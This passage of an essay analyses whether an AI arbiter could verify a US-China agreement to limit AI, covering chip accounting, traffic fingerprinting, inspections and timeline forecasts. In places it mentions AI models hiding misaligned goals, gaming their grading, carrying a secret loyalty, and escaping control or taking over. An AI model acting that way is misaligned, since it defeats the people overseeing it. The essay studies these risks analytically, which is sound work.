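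1. Chip factories and big buyers publish their sales and purchases. This starts with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, which would cost about $100 million.
2. Analysts from many countries go through the lists. Within a year they have accounted for the chips of every company that owns more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s' worth.
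3. About 1% of sales lead to no known location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Half of this computing power turns up in data centres that analysts spot on satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.
4. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Both stop all new training, but existing models keep serving customers. The inspectors fit devices that verify that no training is going on.
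5. The next year, research starts again in the open. New data centres publish logs of what they are doing, and rival companies and governments can search the logs for anything forbidden.

Most findings in the first three steps are arithmetic. If a factory sold 50,000 chips to a company that declares 45,000, the company has to explain the other 5,000. Inspectors can count the chips, so neither government has to trust the other or an AI.

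Checking what the chips are computing is harder, especially for states that will not publish their research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a tap on every wire that connects a data centre to the outside world. The tap records a hash, or fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which the owner must send to a secure facility for checking. Because the fingerprints come from the wire, the state cannot simply submit cleaned-up records prepared afterwards.

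The auditor only needs to check a random sample of the traffic. If an undeclared training run produced 1% of the traffic, a sample of 300 items would have a 95% chance of including some of it.

A mismatch between the data and the fingerprint may only mean a cable was faulty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes a similar system, argues that the two sides need a procedure for widening an investigation until they establish whether the cause was a technical error or malice. It also warns that a state could build a replica of the equipment, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only those that worked reliably. Open-weight arbiters have the same weakness, although a simple device should give an attacker much less to exploit than a large AI model.

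### Cost, speed and coverage

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated in July 2026 that developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for one that costs $10 billion. Governments could easily afford this. A crash programme would take 6 to 18 months.

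Kokotajlo pointed out that the two countries could start today, without any new technology, by sending people to "put their hands on the GPUs" and confirm the chips are cold and switched off. Every service that runs on those chips would also stop. Scher and Thiergart describe a milder version that could also begin at once, in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave the building.

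Others expect the technology to take longer. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, estimates one to two years in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years. The shorter estimates may be optimistic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that Plan A's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still proposing that the government and industry set up hardware testbeds and build a fully verifiable data centre.

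How much the missing chips matter depends on what the agreement forbids. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world's computing power, then 1% is 2.8 million H100s. Plan A can tolerate a hidden stock of that size because it aims to keep any secret project far behind the open ones. Alexander thinks analysts could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and reports the team's estimate that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is much stricter. A thousand H100s, which would fit in one large room, would reach it in about a month at 40% of their top speed, so inspectors would have to find almost every chip to enforce it strictly.

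### Whose inspectors?

Two great powers could have hired a neutral inspector at any time in the past sixty years, but they almost never have. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and on inspectors from an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases.

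The parties' own inspectors can be very thorough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the number of countries involved. Two countries can organise inspections of each other, but a hundred countries would have to organise them for 4,950 pairs. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

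This suggests that Washington and Beijing would have little demand for a neutral fact-finder, human or AI, as long as each would let in the other's inspectors. A government has more reason to believe its own officers than any outsider. However, the data cover only treaties that states concluded, so they omit the cases Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspection would have revealed too much for any deal to be possible. An AI arbiter could be most useful in those cases. Demand might also grow as other countries joined, which most of the world does within a year in Plan A.

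### What the devices cannot settle

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union said this radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Nobody disputed that the building was there, but Moscow took six years to admit that the radar broke the treaty.

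An agreement on AI would produce many disputes like this, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Monitoring might show that a state had trained a model to find flaws in software, but not whether it planned to repair those flaws or exploit them.

This kind of verification also cannot show whether a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues stress that even if inspectors prove that a model stayed under a computing limit or scored below some level on a safety test, somebody still has to work out whether that makes it safe. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that the monitoring will work and regulators will approve a dangerous system anyway. A company might also present dangerous training as harmless alignment research, and it could take an expert to notice. Kokotajlo proposes publishing the research so that rival companies and outside scientists can challenge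 the company's claims. He accepts that this leaves a significant risk, and says that anyone who finds it too great should favour shutting down AI development.

Plan A describes a dispute that evidence does not resolve. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Everybody can see the research, but Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want it banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other and bargain, and both countries eventually ban it.

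*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is not a decision procedure. Governments usually sign agreements to limit later disputes, but here the stronger side would still win every argument, and better information would be the only difference. The critique also questions whether any procedure would suit both countries, since two parties can't outvote each other and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

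A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt something better, but that even a loose arrangement would be a large improvement on the present race. The critic answered that the looseness would stop governments from signing. That seems right, because Plan A asks them to take a large risk. Each country could destroy the other's new data centres, either through remote kill switches or because the centres would stand where the rival could seize them. The plan suggests Mongolia for American centres and Canada for Chinese ones. A government would want to know how it could settle a disagreement before either side destroyed the other's data centres.

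Plan A uses the threat of destroying data centres to address the commitment problem, since a state that breaks the deal could lose what it gained under it. Friedman thinks the threat could backfire because data centres are exposed, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back, and this might tempt a nervous government to strike first during a false alarm. The LessWrong critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on a panel of quarrelling experts to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres ought to be very costly, so that states do it only to prevent something worse. But he concedes that states might fear the economic damage too much to act, and that a country could then call their bluff.

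Friedman also disputes that such a scheme works without trust, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying what they find, and whoever settles disputes. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and a third party to resolve disagreements. An AI arbiter could in principle be that third party and cast the deciding vote, which neither country would give to a foreign government. But if one country had built the AI, the other would object to it as it would to a foreign government.

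### Powerful AI on a few chips

Counting chips works as a verification method only while powerful AI needs many of them. One commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted strict limits on sharing such research, nearly the opposite of what Plan A proposes.

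A member of the team replied that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms. Tighter limits might help, but they would also make it harder for the public to judge how risky AI is. Another participant pointed out that if the two governments kept such an algorithm secret between them, each could run it without the other's knowledge, and their agreement would no longer be verifiable.

Kokotajlo's more general answer is that if a secret project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more chips, could probably get there in a few months, so anyone who fears small projects should worry even more about having no agreement. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it doesn't make small projects easier to find. Alexander accepts that no deal designed on the assumption that the other side will cheat can work once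 university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, and thinks this gives an agreement a few decades at most. An AI arbiter would not extend that period, because it would receive no records from a hidden project.

### AI as an assistant to human inspectors

The two states could also use AI to screen records and have human inspectors make the findings. Suppose a country's data centres produce 100,000 records of computing jobs a year and an inspector needs half a day to check one. Checking them all would take 200 inspectors a full year. If an AI system picked out the 200 most suspicious, one inspector could check those in about five months.

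For example, the AI might flag that one data-centre hall was supposedly answering customers' questions in March but drew power in the steady pattern of a training run. An inspector would visit the hall, read the meter, look at the cabling and ask the operators to run the job again. If this confirmed the suspicion, the inspecting state could present the meter readings and the repeated job as evidence, without anyone having to trust the AI. If the AI was wrong, the inspector would have wasted a trip, whereas a false ruling by a sealed arbiter could end the agreement.

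AI could also ease a staff shortage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate will struggle to hire people who understand the newest systems, particularly when they change every 6 to 24 months.

Inspectors who check the records an AI flags can catch its false alarms, but not the violations it fails to mention. Each state should therefore use its own AI, which has no reason to protect the other side unless somebody has tampered with it. Inspectors should also check some records at random, including ones the AI did not flag.

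Kokotajlo describes a more secretive version for states that will not open their research to the world. Chinese inspectors would bring a device running Chinese AI systems into an American data centre. The AI would read everything and report only whether the Americans were breaking the rules, after which the inspectors would destroy the device. American inspectors would do the same in China. Nobody has built this yet, and the host would need strong assurance that nothing else could leak. But neither country would need a neutral AI, because each would expect the other's to be partisan.

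A yes or no alone would give human inspectors nothing to check, and a partisan AI might answer yes too readily. The two states could also let the device name one hall and one week, so that inspectors would know where to look. With 1,000 halls and 52 weeks, this would release about 16 bits of information, far less than a written explanation.

This division of labour suits questions that a person can settle by looking or measuring. If the AI reported that a piece of alignment research was dangerous training in disguise, the inspectors would have to follow a long technical argument that perhaps only a few people in the world could assess. American and Chinese inspectors, each advised by their own country's AI, might agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the research was for.

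## Forecasts of whether an acceptable arbiter will exist in time

An AI arbiter that both states accepted might settle a dispute about what a piece of research was for, but it would have to arrive before the dispute had done its damage. Whether it does depends on three dates:

- the capability date, when an AI system can do the work
- the acceptance date, when both states agree to rely on that system
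- the deadline, when the decision they needed it for has passed

The arbiter helps only if the first two dates come before the third.

How soon an arbiter is needed depends on the dispute. States can leave a dispute over fishing rights unresolved for decades. A declining state that must choose between fighting now and accepting a worse peace later can wait only as long as it would still gain from fighting. For an agreement to limit AI, the deadline is roughly when one country is so far ahead that it no longer needs to bargain, or when AI systems have escaped human control. Most forecasts concern the deadline for an AI agreement.

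Faster progress in AI brings the capability date closer, but it brings the deadline closer too. It does less for the acceptance date, because much of that delay comes from officials who have to negotiate, test the system and persuade their own governments. Suppose the deadline comes *g* months after the capability date, and acceptance takes *a* months. The arbiter is in time only if *a* is smaller than *g*, so a forecast that AI will be able to arbitrate by 2027 is of little use without some idea of both. (The states can shorten *a* by starting part of the work before a capable system exists.)

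### The hopeful case

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, came up with the idea that AI could end Thucydides traps. The trap is named after the ancient Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. It is a case of the commitment problem that Powell described.

To escape this problem, the two states need an enforcer. The American states created one when they gave a federal government control of the army, but rival great powers never have. States might have stronger guarantees that an AI in control of weapons would keep following fixed rules than they could have for any human institution. A country that outgrew all the others would not need to bargain. But if nobody knew who would win, both sides could do better by having their AIs negotiate a settlement and handing their weapons over to a system that enforced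 it.

States with directly opposed goals can still make such a deal. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, the stronger state had an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If the two could not divide the prize, they could hold a lottery for it with the same odds. The lottery would be worth 80 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker one, while a war would be worth 70 and 10. This fails if a state values its rival's losses for their own sake, but few governments want to harm a rival more than they want to avoid their own losses.

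It is hard to imagine a president handing weapons to a shared AI today. Supporters of the idea reply that armies and economies will increasingly run on AI, so leaders will already depend on AI systems for critical work. They say those same systems would negotiate the deal and explain to leaders why it was better than the alternative.

This is plausible for a leader's own AI but only partly carries over to an arbiter. Beijing might rely on Chinese systems to run its air defences and still refuse to rely on an arbiter that Washington had helped build. The Chinese systems would have to vouch for the arbiter, and they would face the same difficulties in auditing it as people do, though they would perhaps be much more skilled.

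A risky deal can also be worth accepting if it is better than the alternative. Suppose the weaker state values a settlement at 20 if the arbiter is honest and at 0 if it is disloyal, and values a war at 10. It should accept the settlement over war if it thinks the chance of disloyalty is below 50%. If the alternative is instead a continued arms race, which it values at 18, the chance would have to be below 10%.

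A state's standards for an arbiter fall as its prospects get worse, so the weaker state may accept a doubtful one only when the deadline is close. By then the stronger state's prospects will have improved, and a country that expects to be decisively ahead within months has much less reason to submit to anyone's rulings. Both states are most likely to accept an arbiter while neither knows who will win, but that is also a dangerous time, because a government that finds the uncertainty intolerable may attack instead of negotiating.

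In the hopeful case, even AIs only about as capable as a person might be enough as arbiters, if they were trustworthy and very numerous and the alternatives were bad. More intelligent systems would have extra ways to reassure each other, such as training a successor together or keeping its weights in joint custody.

Supporters offer all this as speculation and give no date. They accept that making the deals, verifying them and earning trust could each be slow, and that one country might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. A settlement reached in time could also be bad. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide control of the future between themselves.

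### Starting before the system is ready

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) describes technologies for reasoning and coordination that near-term AI could make possible. Forethought thinks the more sensible world in these sketches should be achievable soon, and hopes they will encourage people to start building the tools now. In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss automated arms inspection and why building thoughtful versions of such tools early could matter.

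Starting early also has risks. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise or plotters prepare a coup. It still says that speeding up some versions would probably be good on balance, partly because better coordination would also help the rest of society resist these abuses.

Early preparation could shorten the time it takes rival states to accept an arbiter, though this does not predict when one will be ready. Two governments could choose a site, agree on rules of evidence, test the sealed machine and write practice disputes before the model they will use is built. They could not audit the model until it existed, and the audit may be the slowest part.

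### The sceptical case

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that his median estimate is that AI companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He thinks superintelligence would probably follow soon after. Part of his evidence is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by itself, measured by how long they would take a person. That length has grown exponentially for years and now seems to be growing even faster, although the best-known test has become too easy to show this clearly.

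Kokotajlo also uses revenue to forecast progress. He estimates that automating the whole economy would bring in about $40 trillion a year, and that a company would have AI capable of this well before it earned that much. If Anthropic's recent growth continued for two years, its revenue would reach $10 trillion. Kokotajlo doesn't expect that, but notes that even OpenAI's slower growth, roughly threefold each year, would produce enormous revenues by the early 2030s. Revenue seems weaker evidence than the coding tasks, since a company can sell a great deal of AI that falls well short of doing every job.

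These forecasts concern the deadline. Kokotajlo's views on alignment bear more closely on whether anybody could trust an arbiter by then. He thinks a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment, for several reasons:

- A capable model that has learned the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test, find the failure and fix it.
- Researchers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design.
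- Safety measures may take time and computing power, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

Kokotajlo expects the alignment work to take more than a year, and is not sure that even a decade would be enough if only humans did it. If the developers first produced a billion trustworthy AI researchers that each thought 100 times as fast as a person, he thinks they could plausibly finish in a few years. An arbiter that controlled weapons would need to be aligned to roughly this standard. On this timeline it would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, probably after superintelligence unless something slowed AI development. A fact-finder whose answers both states could check against their own satellites would need much less alignment work.

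Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if the two countries carried it out, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Overall, he thinks researchers will not solve these problems in time.

The team also wrote shorter scenarios in which the United States and China reach no deal. The talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. An arbiter that could inspect American data centres without revealing their secrets is meant for this situation. In the scenarios, the American president faces the choice in 2028 or 2029, so the arbiter would have to be acceptable by then.

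### How fast AI is moving

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, as did the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that before August. Todd himself predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

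Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Kokotajlo's outlook is closer to theirs than to the superforecasters', so these results are not a good reason to move his dates earlier.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* made a narrower comparison and found smaller errors. It compared a survey's median forecasts with benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering, and clearly wrong only on a test of hacking, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. The errors may be smaller because forecasting a few months ahead is easier than forecasting across the following year.

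If people are still underestimating AI progress, the capability date and the deadline are both nearer than they think. An acceptable arbiter would then be less likely to exist in time, because negotiations that take two or three years would use up more of the time left. AI may speed up some of the work on acceptance, as it already has for proving software correct, but it is less clear that it can speed up decisions by a senate or a politburo.

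The interval also depends on whether AI is accelerating its own development. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. This is some of the better evidence for the hopeful forecasts, since steady progress would leave more time between the first capable arbiter and the deadline. But The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and if the later one is right, the extra time may already be shrinking.

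Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If a takeover did happen in that period, the deadline for an acceptable arbiter would be late 2029 or earlier. The arbiter could also have the same flaw, since developers would probably train it by similar methods.

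Forecasting, including forecasting who would win a war, is one skill relevant to the capability date. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from mid-2026, estimated that the best AI forecasting systems would score about 31 by July on a scale where the top professionals score 36, and would match those professionals about six months later. Predicting public events is only part of a mediator's work, though, and governments would try to deceive a mediator in ways that forecasters don't face.

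Very few forecasts directly concern a shared arbiter. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* does, and in it the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty in 2029. The table shows which date each forecast is relevant to.

| Forecast | When | Date it bears on | About an arbiter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs negotiate and enforce a settlement (Shlegeris's idea) | No date | Acceptance | Directly |
| Rival AIs design a treaty enforcer (*AI 2027*) | 2029, in a story | Acceptance | Directly, as a warning |
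| AI matches the best human forecasters (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) | Around the start of 2027 | Capability | By inference |
| Official US–China dialogue runs its course (Asia Society) | At least one to two years | Acceptance | By inference |
| States can verify rules about data centres (Harack and colleagues) | After a few years of serious effort | Acceptance | By inference |
| AI research is fully automated (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028, median | Deadline | By inference |
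| High risk of AI takeover (Christiano) | By late 2029 | Deadline | By inference |

Someone could accept all five forecasts by inference and still expect a simple fact-finder to exist in time, if the two governments moved quickly. It would be much harder to accept them and still expect an arbiter with command of weapons.

### What the two governments have agreed

When rival states will accept an AI arbiter depends mostly on their governments, and so far China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI. According to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

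Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

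The incident channel somewhat resembles the Cold War hotline, but neither side has explained when it would use it, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the announcement. This was still true in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

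On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi publicly urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

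An arbiter that finds facts or proposes terms would fit within these principles, since people would decide what to do with its answers, but one that commanded weapons would not. The governments could require a human officer to approve each use of force, but then the commitment problem would return, because the officer's government could order a refusal. The most ambitious version of the hopeful case therefore requires both countries to reverse a position they have only just taken. They might do so if AI comes to run their armed forces anyway, but the November statements are evidence against that.

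The pace is also discouraging. Almost two months after the leaders announced the incident channel, neither government had published rules for using it. To use an arbiter, they would have to agree on the model, the machine it runs on, access to records and the consequences of a ruling. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

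### An arbiter that comes too late

Suppose that in January 2028 an AI system becomes able to check data-centre records and interpret an agreement. The two governments then spend 30 months negotiating, building the sealed machine and auditing the model, which would be far less than the thirteen years the American-Russian radiation detector took. They accept the arbiter in July 2030.

Suppose also that AI companies fully automate AI research at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date, and that one country is decisively ahead a year later. The deadline would be December 2029, and the arbiter would be ready seven months too late.

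If the two governments did 12 months of the work in advance, during 2027, they could accept the system in July 2029, with five months to spare. This is the best argument for Forethought's advice, although it assumes that they would spend 2027 preparing for a capable system that nobody had yet built.

The leading country could also slow down by itself. If the United States led by four months and gave up the whole lead, the deadline would move to April 2030 and the arbiter would still be three months late. Kokotajlo's team thinks a president determined to stay ahead of China could slow down by a few months at most.

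However, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, according to 80,000 Hours, so an American delay would also slow China. If each month of American delay slowed China by 0.6 months, the American lead would shrink by only 0.4 months. The United States could then wait 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 months before losing its lead. The deadline would move to October 2030, and the arbiter would arrive three months before it. The 0.6 figure is only an assumption, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

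### A slowdown that had to come first

An agreement between the two countries could add far more time. If they signed a ten-year slowdown in 2029, the deadline would move from December 2029 to December 2039. An arbiter they accepted in July 2030 would then have more than nine years to be useful, and its builders could spend some of those years on alignment.

But they would have to sign the slowdown before December 2029, at least seven months before they had an arbiter both could accept. It would probably be the hardest agreement the two countries had ever made, and they would have to make it without a neutral party to settle their disputes. The arbiter would come too late unless they reached this agreement, and reaching it would mean they had already solved the problem the arbiter was supposed to solve.

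This circularity does more damage to the claim that an AI arbiter will make the first great agreement possible than to the claim that one could help preserve an agreement. In Plan A, a 2031 dispute over AI that keeps learning ends in bargaining and threats between two presidents. By then an arbiter could offer an interpretation of the agreement that neither president had written, and people would have had a year or more to watch it work.

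The two countries may also have reasons to slow down even if they do not trust each other. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly to a country's enemies, whereas advanced AI could turn on the country that built it or help a president become a dictator. Plan A also allows for ordinary bargaining. For example, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing its research, and in return it would keep its advantage in computing power.

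Things other than a treaty could also postpone the deadline. AI progress might slow on its own, or American regulation might slow both countries, as in the example. If an arbiter could arrive in time only through a deal like Plan A, the team's own odds would cap the chance of that at 5–20%. The other possibilities raise that figure, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Building up from small agreements

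Supporters of AI-brokered settlements answer the circularity objection by arguing that states can begin with agreements so limited that neither loses much if the arbiter is wrong, and add more as they gain confidence. Supporters expect this to lead towards comprehensive settlements, possibly very fast by the standards of human diplomacy, because a state that finds a settlement acceptable would rather make it permanent than leave it open to challenge.

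In 2027, for instance, the two governments could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and ask an older open model whether each reported event met the definition, with either government free to ignore the answer. In 2028, they could run the same model inside a sealed machine to compare chip sales with purchases. By 2029, they would have a working machine, officials who knew how to run it and two years of answers to study. They could then use it in negotiating a slowdown, so they would not need a slowdown before they had an arbiter.

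Kokotajlo expects agreements to accumulate in a similar way once a basic deal exists. The two countries might later agree, for example, not to train AI to be especially persuasive. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He also argues that a deal grows stronger each year because breaking it would destroy more of what both sides had built under it.

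The history of arms control partly supports the reply. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, agreed on the first limits on strategic weapons in 1972 and accepted the intrusive inspections of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Each step probably made the next one easier, but the process took 24 years. In the example, only three years remain before December 2029, so the United States and China would have to move about eight times as fast.

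A series of small agreements would eventually lead to one that was different in kind. States can accept an arbiter's view of an incident report because little depends on it. A limit on AI changes how much power each state will have in later disputes, so a government that had followed the arbiter's advice for years might still reject its advice on such a limit. An arbiter with a secret loyalty would also have handled the small cases fairly. Two years of good answers would therefore show that the machine and the procedure worked, but they would be much weaker evidence that the model had no secret loyalty.
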